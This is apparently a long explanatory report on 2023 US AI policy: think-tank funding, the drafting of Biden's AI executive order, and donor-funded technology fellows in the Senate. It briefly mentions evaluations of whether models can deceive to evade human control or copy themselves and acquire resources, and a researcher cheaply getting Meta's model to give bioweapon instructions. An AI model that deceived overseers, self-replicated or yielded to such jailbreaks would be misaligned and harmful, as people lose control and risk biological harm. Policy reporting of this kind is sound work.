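Improvements in AI are the simplest explanation for the shift. They helped RAND's warnings find an audience, but they don't explain why Matheny gave his. ChatGPT and GPT-4 let anyone see what language models could do, and they made legislators want advice. At the Senate's September forum, an AI researcher said that his team had spent $800 and a few hours getting Meta's AI to give instructions for a biological weapon, and Hassan repeated the story at Alstott's hearing. But Matheny had raised the danger of AI-designed pathogens on 8 March, six days before OpenAI released GPT-4, and RAND's own experiment later found no measurable help from the chatbots of that summer.

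Donors' money also arrived after Matheny's first warnings. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* dates Open Philanthropy's gift of $5.5 million to April 2023. Matheny could spend it as he chose, and he used it for a technology policy training programme and a research fund. Politico reported a further $10 million for biosecurity in May. Open Philanthropy lists a biosecurity gift on the same terms as $14 million, so it may have increased the amount later. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a gift of $10.5 million in October, which brought the year's total to at least $26 million.

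The order of events doesn't rule out an influence, since Matheny could have expected the money before he received it. But Open Philanthropy said it made the April gift largely because it admired his earlier work, including at CSET, so it already knew his concerns. The money probably had more effect on the scale of RAND's work, by letting it train and employ more people on the subject.

CSET is the best evidence against the idea that donors' money determined what think tanks told Congress. It depended on Open Philanthropy far more than RAND did, yet Murdick, its witness, was the one who doubted that chatbots mattered much to biological attacks.

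Longstanding concern among its people best explains RAND's turn to frontier AI. Matheny, who had long worked on biosecurity and the risks of new technology, came to RAND before ChatGPT appeared, and a former White House colleague with similar concerns was soon working for him. At CNAS, Open Philanthropy had been funding work on the dangers of advanced technology since 2017, so it is harder to tell how much of the change came from the staff's own concerns and how much from the funding. ChatGPT's success mattered at both think tanks because it gave their staff a reason to speak up and legislators a reason to listen.

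All three organisations told Politico that donors did not control their work. Hiday said that RAND's rules prevent funders from influencing its analysis, and that the year's gifts did not affect its recommendations about long-term dangers. In September 2023, Matheny had taken a seat on the trust that Anthropic set up to help oversee the company. RAND had reviewed the position, and Hiday called him a "financially disinterested trustee". CNAS said that it takes no institutional positions and accepts money only for purposes that fit its mission. CSET said that it has complete discretion over its research and recommendations, and pointed out that some of its researchers focus on present harms.

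RAND's experiment supports Hiday. Alstott oversaw the research programme it belonged to, and Mouton and colleagues thanked Matheny for stressing the importance of the subject, but they still published a result that undercut what Alstott had told the Senate four months earlier. The study credits "gifts from RAND supporters and income from operations" without naming any donor, so it does not show whether Open Philanthropy funded the work.

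## Who shaped the US executive order of October 2023?

A few days before President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, Jason Matheny told RAND staff at a meeting that the think tank had helped the White House draft it. Politico obtained a recording and reported his remark that December. The order was the most important American AI policy of 2023, so it matters how much RAND and other think tanks contributed to it.

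The order is long, though, and reports of RAND's work mostly concern its fourth section, on safety and security. Other groups pressed for the parts on discrimination and jobs, and Biden's staff decided what to include.

### From a laptop demonstration to a signature

Arati Prabhakar, the director of OSTP, introduced Biden to ChatGPT on a laptop in the Oval Office. WIRED's *The Behind the Scenes Technowizardry of Arati Prabhakar* (2024) dates the demonstration to March 2023, but *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023) cites a White House official who said it took place in April. The press began to cover the Future of Life Institute's open letter on 29 March, so the letter can't have prompted the demonstration if Prabhakar gave it before then.

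The office of Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, managed the work that followed. By 20 June it was preparing federal action on AI, and top officials were meeting two or three times a week, according to Fortune (2023). Zients's deputy, Bruce Reed, led the effort across government. Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI* says Reed had been President Clinton's chief domestic policy adviser and later Biden's chief of staff when Biden was vice president. Neither Reed nor Zients had made a career in AI policy, but like Ollie Ilott in London, they knew how to get departments to finish things. They also worked to persuade companies to sign the voluntary commitments, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024).

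Ben Buchanan, special adviser on AI in Zients's office from June, supplied the specialist knowledge. He describes the sequence of events in his public accounts but doesn't say who wrote which clause. At CSIS, Gregory Allen asked him whether Biden's AI policies were consistent with one another, and Buchanan replied that the same people had written them. He can't have meant this literally, since he then credited the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights to Alondra Nelson and her team, most of whom had left by the spring of 2023.

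The White House also listened to many people outside government. On 20 June Biden met critics of the technology companies in San Francisco, including Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and Jim Steyer, whose organisation, Common Sense Media, later hired Reed. In written comments to OSTP that July, CNAS (2023) recommended making safeguards for frontier models a condition of government contracts. It also called for a new regulator for frontier AI, which only Congress could create.

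Former President Barack Obama played an unusual role. He and Biden discussed AI over lunch in June, according to Landers and Barr. Obama then met industry leaders, academics, advocates and members of Congress. The Blaze, citing NBC News, reports that he also gave his views on the order to Zients, Reed and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser. Zients called Obama's advice "critical". This account comes mainly from aides to the two presidents, who had reason to portray both men favorably. None of the aides credits Obama with a particular provision.

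The NSC appears less often in these accounts. Buchanan had come from its staff and Sullivan was in touch with Obama, but Landers and Barr report that the Commerce and Homeland Security departments took the lead in developing national security recommendations. The NSC's clearest assignment came after the signing. It was to write a separate memorandum on AI and national security with the chief of staff, according to the White House summary in The Markup's *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address* (2023).

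Biden reviewed the order with his aides on Thursday 26 October. The meeting was planned for 30 minutes but lasted 70, in the same week as a mass shooting in Maine and during the war in Gaza. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) also reports that AI had come up at two Cabinet meetings and two meetings of his science advisers. White House staff like to describe a president as curious and in charge, but the hours he spent are some evidence that the subject had his attention, and therefore the attention of departments that wanted to please him.

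### What developers had to report

Section 4.2 of the order is the part closest to the specialists' concerns. In it, Biden invoked the Defense Production Act and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from anyone developing a "dual-use foundation model".

The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) defines such a model as one that:

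- learns from broad data, generally without human labels
- has at least tens of billions of parameters
- works in a wide range of contexts
- performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

The order's examples of dangerous tasks include helping non-experts to make biological weapons, finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and using deception to evade human control. Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected the model from theft, who owned its weights (its trained parameters), and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make the model misbehave. Until the government published testing guidance, the reports also had to cover any tests of whether the model could copy itself.

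Officials can't easily tell before training whether a model will meet that definition, so the order also set provisional compute thresholds. A company had to report if it used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, or more than 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second and fast enough connections between its machines. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days, but real training runs are less efficient and would take longer.

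In Senate testimony in September, RAND's Jeff Alstott described 10²⁶ operations as several times more than anyone had used before. So the general threshold applied to planned models but probably to none already available to the public. This made the threshold easier for companies to accept and gave Commerce time to prepare. The order required Commerce to replace the thresholds with its own technical conditions and keep them up to date.

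Biden did not claim the power to stop a model's release. Buchanan told the Washington AI Network that the order "doesn't limit what they can develop".

### Where the provisions came from

The table gives the earliest known proposal for each main provision. The link between a proposal and a provision is "documented" if a participant or the order identifies the source, "probable" if an earlier proposal resembles the provision and the proposal's supporters could reach the drafters, and "unknown" otherwise.

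| Provision | Earliest known proposal | Link to the order |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by developers under the Defense Production Act | Matheny's Senate testimony, April 2023 | Probable |
| Threshold of 10²⁶ operations | Matheny's House testimony, June 2023 | Probable |
| Threshold of 10²³ for biological models | None known before the order | Unknown |
| Checks on foreign cloud customers | President Trump's Executive Order 13984, January 2021 | Documented |
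| Reports when those customers train large models | Matheny's Senate testimony, March 2023, in a more general form | Probable |
| Standards for red-team tests | Companies' voluntary commitments, July 2023 | Documented |
| Screening of synthetic nucleic acids | Federal guidance for DNA suppliers, 2010 | Documented |
| Civil rights | Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, by Nelson's team at OSTP, October 2022 | Documented |
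| Protections for workers | Unions and their allies, no single author known | Probable |
| Immigration of AI specialists | National Security Commission on AI, March 2021 | Unknown |

Matheny appears three times, but a resemblance between the order and his testimony is weaker evidence of his influence than it looks. In March, for example, he recommended watermarking to detect deepfakes and machine-written text, and the order included plans for labelling and watermarking AI-generated content. His proposal may have helped, but Biden had his own reasons. Reed told Boak and O'Brien about the fake images and cloned voices Biden had encountered, and they report that the possibility of false images led him to make labelling a priority. Biden also wanted to protect older people from telephone scammers who imitate a relative's voice.

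The White House may also have arrived at the 10²⁶ threshold independently of Matheny. The largest existing model had used a few times 10²⁵ operations or somewhat less. A threshold of 10²⁵ would probably have caught models already on sale, and one of 10²⁷ might have caught nothing for years, so most people looking for a round number just above the largest model would have chosen 10²⁶. A July 2023 paper on regulating frontier AI, co-written by GovAI researchers, used the same figure. The match would be much stronger evidence of Matheny's influence if he and the White House had both chosen an unusual number, such as 3.7 × 10²⁵.

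The order's use of the Defense Production Act is a more distinctive match, because Matheny had suggested using that law for the same purpose six months earlier. But Zients already knew about the act, because he had run Biden's response to COVID, in which the administration used it to speed up the supply of vaccines. If Matheny contributed anything, it was the idea that the government could also use the act to get information about AI.

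Nobody has explained the threshold for biological models, which is a thousand times lower than the general one. Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, discussed AI and pandemics at length six weeks before the signing, but gave no separate figure for biological models. Developers usually train these models with far less computing power than language models need, so the general threshold would have missed nearly all of them. This explains why someone wanted a lower threshold, but not who chose this one.

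The cloud computing section of Biden's order builds on an order Trump signed on the last full day of his first term. Trump's order called for rules to make American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, because hackers were renting American servers. Biden's order cites Trump's and uses its definitions, but adds that cloud companies should also report when a foreign customer trains a large model with potential for cyber attacks. In March, Matheny had wanted the government to consider tracking what powerful AI hardware "is being used for", which is similar but much broader. Alstott wanted checks on anyone who ran a very large computation. Biden was relying on emergency powers against foreign threats, which may be why his reporting rule covered only foreign customers.

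Red-team tests came into the order through the July commitments. Buchanan says the White House used the order to hold companies to their promise of testing. The companies were already running such tests before they made the commitments. The Blueprint had also included a more general call for testing before release. The section on red-team tests therefore had supporters in every camp and should not be credited to just one.

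The health department had published guidance for suppliers on screening synthetic DNA in 2010, and the executive order told OSTP to build on existing government guidance. RAND and others added an argument about urgency. Matheny and Alstott both told senators that AI could make engineered pathogens more dangerous, and the order gives almost the same reason for screening. The drafters could also have taken this reason from biosecurity specialists, who had been worried about AI for some time.

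AI specialists had less influence on the parts about workers and immigration. Boak and O'Brien report that labour and civil rights groups put significant pressure on the White House to consider harm AI was already doing. In the order, Biden promised workers "a seat at the table, including through collective bargaining". He was close to the unions throughout his presidency, so the order would probably have included a passage like this whatever experts advised.

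On immigration, he wanted foreign AI specialists to come to America "not just to study, but to stay". In 2021, Eric Schmidt's commission had asked the government to make it easier for such people to immigrate, and researchers at CSET and CNAS had studied the subject. But technology companies and universities also wanted this, and no drafter has said whose advice influenced the order.

### What RAND did

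"Think Tank Tied to Tech Billionaires Played Key Role in Biden's AI Order", Brendan Bordelon's December 2023 article in Politico, makes the fullest public claim about RAND's role. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the commerce committee, relied on it in a letter to Matheny on 13 September 2024. According to the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Politico reported that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. A RAND spokesperson described a smaller role, in which RAND made initial recommendations for some provisions.

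These accounts may differ mainly in emphasis. Someone who sends a page of proposed legal text may call it a written draft, even if it looks more like an initial recommendation after lawyers and six departments have rewritten it. Judging which description is fairer would require comparing RAND's text with the final order. Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in detail and to name everyone there who had worked on the order or advised the government about it, and a complete answer would do much to settle the question.

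It is less clear whether Matheny himself took part. Cruz wrote that he had "openly admitted" RAND's help, but Matheny was recorded at an internal meeting, not speaking in public, and he was describing RAND's work rather than his own. Cruz's summary of the Politico report identifies Alstott by his job title but doesn't name his colleagues, who could have included Matheny. On this evidence, Matheny knew of the work and had publicly argued for several of the order's main ideas, but there is no good reason to say he helped write it.

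Alstott was well placed to help because he had worked at both the NSC and OSTP. He would have known how to write a proposal that officials could use, and probably whom to send it to. Outsiders could send comments to OSTP, as CNAS did, but few had worked at either office.

A comparison of the two texts does not bear out Cruz's claim that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations.

| Alstott's recommendation | What section 4 of the order did |
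|---|---|
| Owners of large computing clusters report them, secure them and check who uses them | Required reports on clusters, but set no security standard for them and planned checks only on foreign cloud customers |
| Developers protect powerful models from theft | Required developers to report their protections, without setting a minimum |
| Independent assessors examine models, and unsafe ones can be held back | Required developers to report their own tests, with no power to hold a model back |
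| Companies and government share safety problems under legal protection | Had no equivalent |
| Sellers of synthetic DNA and DNA-making machines check their customers | Planned a voluntary screening system, with pressure through federal research funding |
| Manufacturers screen genetic material above a set length, for example 50 base pairs | Included screening of sequences in the same system, and left the details to OSTP and other agencies |

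The order covers the subjects of five recommendations by Alstott, but the White House usually asked for information where he wanted to impose a duty. Only the reports on computing clusters are close to his proposal, and even there the White House chose a higher threshold than his example of 10,000 advanced chips. Reaching that threshold, 10²⁰ operations per second, would take between 50,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of the time, depending on the precision of the arithmetic.

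Alstott's most ambitious idea, that the government could hold back an unsafe model, is not in the order, most likely because existing law did not allow it. Buchanan said in 2024 that the White House was using its executive authority "to the fullest" and that further powers were a matter for Congress. An outside expert's proposal could survive in an executive order only if it fitted an existing statute. Alstott's testimony was also aimed at senators, who could pass new laws, so the drafts he sent to the White House may have been closer to the final text.

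Cruz also accused RAND more broadly of helping to write rules that served established AI companies. Matheny's seat on Anthropic's trust was awkward for the head of an organisation advising on rules for Anthropic and its competitors, even if he had no money at stake. But the reporting rules fell mainly on the largest developers, which weakens the accusation. Cruz's letter also carelessly described Open Philanthropy as the charitable arm of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, when its money comes mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna.

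RAND's staff therefore probably influenced the content of section 4, perhaps a good deal. There is no similar evidence that they influenced the decision to issue an order or its date. Zients's office was at work by June, and Biden had told his staff to move fast. RAND may have saved the drafters some weeks by sending text that officials could edit, but nobody has published the dates of its drafts.

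### The people who carried it out

Biden's order gave most of the work to existing departments. Reed convened their senior officials as the White House AI Council on 29 January 2024, just after the first 90-day deadlines, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also enforces the chip controls, collected the reports from developers. A new AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on what developers should test.

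Elizabeth Kelly, who had helped shape the order as an economic policy adviser at the White House, became the institute's first director in February 2024 and took charge of carrying out part of the order. Buchanan called her "a key partner in the executive order". She was new to technical AI safety, but she knew the order and the people behind it. Elham Tabassi, who had led NIST's work on its AI risk framework, became chief technology officer.

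Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced five more appointments in April:

- Paul Christiano, who had advised Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, became head of AI safety.
- Adam Russell, a former manager of research programmes for the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon, became chief vision officer.
- Mara Quintero Campbell, from elsewhere in the Commerce Department, became acting chief operating officer and chief of staff.
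- Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford University, became a senior adviser.
- Mark Latonero, who had worked on AI policy at OSTP and on human rights at Data & Society, became head of international engagement.

Of these seven people, only Christiano came from the circle of researchers who had long worried about AI escaping human control, but he was a significant choice. In early 2023 his Alignment Research Center had tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources, one of the dangers on which the order requested test results. Few people had experience of such tests, so the institute would have struggled to replace him, though it could probably have found another economic adviser or operations chief within weeks.

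Buchanan said in June 2024 that the institute would publish its first guidance by the end of July and begin testing companies' models that summer; the companies had promised early access. On the order's first anniversary, the White House (2024) announced that agencies had completed more than one hundred actions on schedule. This was the administration's own count, and many of the actions were reports, plans or guidance, which are easier to finish on time than binding rules. Still, agencies often miss such deadlines, and Reed's regular attention must have helped.

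### What remained after January 2025

In December 2024, with six weeks left in office, Buchanan told CSIS that he expected "far more continuity than not" under Trump. He thought the two administrations would disagree about how domestic agencies used AI, but not much about computing infrastructure, safety or competition with China. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office.

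The revocation removed the order's basis for compulsory reports on models and clusters. Commerce had proposed permanent rules for developers and for cloud companies in 2024 but had finished neither, so Trump had no regulation to repeal. The guidance NIST had already published remained available to any company that wanted to use it, and the new administration kept the idea of requiring federally funded researchers to buy DNA from suppliers that screen their orders.

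Kelly left the institute in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. In June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its focus to national security and American competitiveness. It still tested frontier models for cyber and biological dangers, by agreement with the companies. So the specialists' concern with dangerous capabilities survived the end of the order better than the order's language on equity did, partly because that concern was easy to describe as national security.

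Buchanan's prediction briefly looked stronger in spring 2026. On 7 May, Fortune's *Trump's AI policy team is on the cusp of implementing many Biden-era* (2026) reported that Trump was considering an executive order that would bring back some of the approach his advisers had criticised. Two weeks later he backed off. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks played a key role in persuading him not to sign.

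## What did technology fellows do in the Senate in 2023?

President Biden could order developers to report on their models, but only Congress could give the government the power to block a dangerous one. Several senators wanted to legislate on AI in 2023, but few of their staff understood it. Some of these senators turned to fellows paid by outside organisations.

In October 2023, Politico's investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that fellows paid with Open Philanthropy's money worked for most of the senators leading on AI. The fellows were well placed, but it is hard to find an AI bill that one of them is known to have written. Congress passed neither of the year's two most ambitious plans, a licensing scheme and a comprehensive AI law.

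### Why Congress borrows experts

About ten years earlier, Travis Moore was legislative director for Congressman Henry Waxman and had to work out Waxman's position on a cybersecurity bill. He found nobody in Congress who could answer his technical questions, so he asked a big technology company. He told Bordelon (2023) in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that this made him "deeply uncomfortable". In late 2015 he founded TechCongress, which has sent technologists to congressional offices every year since.

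Congress had its own analysts at the Office of Technology Assessment until it closed the office in 1995. Moore blames the closure and tight staff budgets for the shortage of expertise. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, says Congress has struggled with urgent science and technology issues for at least a decade.

Fellowships ease the shortage but don't end it. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, told Bordelon that technology fellows typically leave within a year or two, so lawmakers build little lasting expertise. Moore said that two thirds of his fellows wanted to stay in Congress but just under a third could, which suggests that offices lacked the money to keep people they had trained.

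### Three fellowship programmes

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), TechCongress and the Horizon Institute for Public Service ran the main programmes sending AI specialists to Congress in 2023. The table draws on Bordelon's reporting, TechCongress' *Announcing our June 2023 Fellows' Placements* (2023) and an interview with Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023).

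| | AAAS | TechCongress | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | About 1973 | Late 2015 | 2022 |
| Fellows in 2023 | More than 270, plus six in AI | 24 planned | 20 in the new class |
| Funders | Mostly the federal government, science foundations and nonprofits | LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman at first, later the Knight and Ford foundations | Open Philanthropy at first, later other donors too |
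| People it chose | Scientists and engineers | Technologists with a general interest in policy | Specialists, mostly in AI or biotechnology |
| Hosts | Congress and federal agencies | Congress | Congress, federal agencies and think tanks |

Zwetsloot got the idea for Horizon while recruiting for CSET. He met people who knew the technology well but had never worked in policy, and found them risky to hire. It was often easier to hire policy people and teach them some AI. Horizon instead teaches technical people about policy. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year and junior fellows earned $70,000. Zwetsloot said higher pay might attract people who would never accept a government salary afterwards.

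At TechCongress, by contrast, Moore considered it a red flag if an applicant wanted to work only on AI. One of his fellows that year, Andre Barbe, covered semiconductors, data privacy and connectivity as well as AI.

At a dinner in July 2023, Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised both Microsoft and OpenAI, told the chief executive of AAAS that its next class of fellows would arrive too late to help Congress with AI. Mundie then wrote to friends, many of whom ran technology companies, to raise money for a special group. By October, six AI fellows, five of them with PhDs, were working in Senate offices. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the money. AAAS said that none of these companies could influence which fellows were chosen or where they worked.

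AAAS found and placed six AI specialists in about three months, so the Senate could get such people quickly without a program built for AI. But AAAS could move that fast partly because it had been placing scientists for 50 years, and its fellows still arrived after the Senate's first big AI meeting in September. Horizon had put a fellow in the office of one of the leading senators more than a year before that meeting.

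Horizon also gave AAAS $150,000 for the new AI fellows, and it gave TechCongress $240,000 in grants, according to tax data compiled by Impala. Horizon's donors therefore supported somewhat more of the fellows in Congress than a count of Horizon's own fellows would suggest.

### Which offices had fellows?

Most offices described their Horizon fellows to Politico in general terms. The table adds fellows from the other two programmes.

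| Office | Fellows in 2023 | What the office said about its Horizon fellow |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Martin Heinrich, Democrat | Horizon, AI; AAAS, AI | Always worked under senior aides and legislative staff |
| Senator Mike Rounds, Republican | Horizon, AI; AAAS, AI | Did not reply |
| Senator Todd Young, Republican | Horizon, biosecurity | Had "limited involvement in AI policymaking" |
| Senator Richard Blumenthal, Democrat | Horizon, AI | Would not say whether the fellow worked on licensing |
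| Senate Commerce Committee | Horizon, AI, later hired full-time; TechCongress, AI and other subjects | Worked largely on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act |
| House Science Committee | Horizon, AI; TechCongress, AI research and standards | Worked under policy staff on the committee's AI priorities |

AAAS also sent AI fellows to Senators Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy and Mark Kelly and to the Senate Banking Committee. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists Barbe, its fellow at Senate Commerce, as working for the committee's Republicans. Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, later objected to outside specialists in the Biden administration, though Republican offices had used donor-funded fellows themselves.

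Only two of these Horizon fellows were in Congress before ChatGPT. Max Katz joined Heinrich's office in the summer of 2022 to work on technology, energy and the Senate AI Caucus, a group of senators interested in AI. Julia Pan went to a Senate Commerce subcommittee and is probably the fellow the committee later hired. The others almost certainly arrived in 2023. If that year's class also started in the summer, they came after the Senate's leaders had decided to act on AI.

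Young's office said its biosecurity fellow was mainly helping him with his work as a member of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. This person was therefore not an AI fellow, though biosecurity and AI overlapped somewhat. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*, Young said one of the scariest things he had learned was that AI could be used to develop "a wickedly lethal biological weapon". He might have learned this from his fellow, from the commission, or from one of the many other people warning about it that year.

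### Schumer's forums and roadmap

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, promised bipartisan AI legislation in April 2023. Young, Rounds and Heinrich agreed to help, and the four senators first met as a group on 17 May, the day after Sam Altman of OpenAI asked Congress to regulate AI. They then met or spoke almost weekly. In June Schumer announced a plan for legislation, the SAFE Innovation Framework, and in July he predicted a package within months. He expected each Senate committee to contribute ideas on its own subjects.

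These senators did not need fellows to interest them in AI. Heinrich, an engineer, had co-founded the AI Caucus in 2019. Young had co-sponsored an AI bill in 2017, and Rounds had been the top Republican on the Armed Services cyber panel since 2017. They also had experienced staff. Daniel Lerner, for example, spent almost ten years with the Armed Services Committee and worked closely with Rounds on cyber security. Schumer led the project himself, and Politico named no Horizon fellow in his office.

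The group organised three closed briefings for senators over the summer, then the nine Insight Forums. Schumer wanted to do "years of work in just months", according to MeriTalk. Altman, Jack Clark of Anthropic and the AI ethics expert Rumman Chowdhury attended the first forum, according to news accounts cited in CDIA's *Topics and Issues*. Speakers at the second, on innovation, included the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Amanda Ballantyne of the technology institute of the AFL-CIO union federation, according to *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, published by Schumer's office.

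Fortune (2023) counted 165 guests across the nine forums, so even a fellow with strong opinions was competing with many other people, several of them far more famous. The last two forums covered "doomsday scenarios" and national security. Rounds said afterwards that the group had "five or six" bills in mind but would not name them, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023).

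The senators published a roadmap in May 2024 instead of a comprehensive bill. It was 31 pages long (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*, 2024). Its eight priorities included $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI and a comprehensive data privacy law. The senators also wanted AI systems to be transparent, according to Akin Gump's *Senate AI Working Group Releases Long-Anticipated Roadmap for AI Policy* (2024). They left the committees free to disagree. A week before the roadmap came out, Young was asked whether Congress would pass a big AI bill and answered "Not in the really near term", The Washington Times (2024) reported.

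The roadmap is some evidence against the fear that Open Philanthropy's network would take over the Senate's agenda. The senators recommended a law on privacy, one of the subjects Deborah Raji had feared they would neglect. Their largest specific request was for more spending on AI. They took the $32 billion figure from the 2021 report of Eric Schmidt's National Security Commission on AI, whose influence on the roadmap seems easier to trace than that of any other specialists.

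The Senate's AI roadmap did little to satisfy critics of the technology companies. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) found that most reactions were negative, though some in industry, including IBM's chief executive, praised the roadmap.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley worked separately from Schumer's group. By the time Politico's investigation appeared, they had announced a framework that would have required companies to get a government licence to work on advanced AI. This was much closer to what some people in Open Philanthropy's network wanted than Schumer's roadmap was.

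Blumenthal's Horizon fellow had come straight from OpenAI. When Politico asked whether the fellow was helping with the licensing plan, a spokesperson said only that the senator "makes his own, independent decisions on policy" and puts consumers before industry. Offices often decline to discuss what individual staff do, so this reply doesn't confirm that the fellow was helping.

Even if the fellow did help, Blumenthal could easily have got the idea of licensing elsewhere. Altman had recommended licences at a hearing Blumenthal chaired, and Jeff Alstott's licensing plan was already circulating in Congress. A fellow would probably have had more influence on the details, such as which models needed a licence, than on the decision to propose licensing.

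### What Politico claimed

Politico's investigation made several claims, and some have much better support than others.

Its claim about Open Philanthropy's money was correct. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that Zwetsloot and his colleagues had at first run the fellowship as consultants, and that Open Philanthropy had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows. He would not say how much it had spent since the first grant. Zwetsloot said that Horizon was now independent, but did not answer when asked how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy.

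Tax filings compiled by Grantable show $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million of this, or 39%. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money for other donors, so the original source of nearly half the total is hard to trace.

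Politico was also right about where the fellows worked. It took much of its information from Horizon's own website, and most of the offices answered questions about their fellows. Lazzaro (2023) retold the story for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* and wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". That goes too far for the fellows, since Horizon published their names and hosts, although a senator could easily have missed the connection between Horizon and its main donor.

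The claim that fellows "appear to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills" was weaker. Politico's evidence was a web page on which Open Philanthropy told applicants that they would help draft legislation, and photographs of at least two Horizon fellows, from Heinrich's and Rounds's offices, at the September forum. The web page describes what fellows might do, and the photographs show only that these fellows attended. Their attendance was unsurprising, because senators' staff were encouraged to go to the forums.

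Politico also claimed that the network was pushing Washington to focus on long-term risks. That is a fair description of Open Philanthropy, but it is less certain that it applies to the fellows. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon took no policy positions and refused money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes. Fellows agreed on their work with their hosts and covered subjects including digital infrastructure in Africa and auditing AI tools for equity. This is evidence against the idea that Horizon gave fellows instructions.

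The final claim was that the network's proposals might benefit AI companies it had close ties to. Besides Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic, Politico listed several personal and business links. Altman had led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, in 2016. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic. But Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing, one of those proposals, in June 2023 because the idea "looks like picking winners".

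### Did any of the fellows' work become law?

A Horizon fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee worked on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, which is the strongest link between a Horizon fellow and an enacted law. The fellow most likely worked on carrying out the act, because Biden signed it in August 2022, when the first fellows were just arriving, and senators had been negotiating it for much longer.

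In July 2023 Heinrich, Young, Rounds and Cory Booker introduced S. 2714, a bill to give AI researchers shared access to computing power, data and training. Three of the four sponsors had a Horizon fellow that year. Katz would have been an obvious person to consult because he had spent years helping scientists use supercomputers, but Heinrich's office has not said that he worked on the bill. Neither the bill nor the Blumenthal–Hawley licensing plan had become law when that Congress ended in January 2025.

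By autumn 2023 the AI Caucus had promoted 15 bipartisan bills that became law, according to Bloomberg Government. They mostly concerned research, the security threat from deepfakes, and the government's own use of AI. Heinrich and Rob Portman founded the caucus three years before Horizon existed, so Horizon could not have contributed to its early successes. Fellows from the older programmes may have helped with some of them.

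In a seemingly similar case in August 2025, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies serve American customers before foreign ones. His office did not answer when asked whether the fellow had helped shape it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The Senate added the measure to its annual defence bill, but the final law did not include it.

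When The Chronicle of Philanthropy asked Zwetsloot for highlights of the first year, he gave one specific example. A fellow had helped run the health department's programme of free COVID tests and masks, in a new office that might otherwise have struggled to find staff. He expected most of the benefits to be "more nebulous and long-term", with more people able to answer policymakers' questions about technology. He may well be right, but that kind of help can rarely be identified in the text of a bill.

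Fellows could also have mattered by stopping bad ideas or correcting mistakes before anyone outside the office saw them. A senator who got a technical question answered in an afternoon, without calling a technology company as Moore once did, was probably better off. Such help seems a good reason to have fellows but weak evidence that they were responsible for the Senate's AI policy.

### Horizon since 2023

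The Horizon Institute for Public Service says in a job advertisement that it has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022, with another 35 in its 2026 class, the largest so far. It also says every fellow has found a host. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

According to Horizon's text in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), over 90% of former fellows moved into full-time jobs in policy and government. This figure isn't directly comparable to the third of TechCongress fellows who could stay in Congress, because it includes jobs outside Congress. A fellow who moves to a think tank does not fill the gap in a senator's office.

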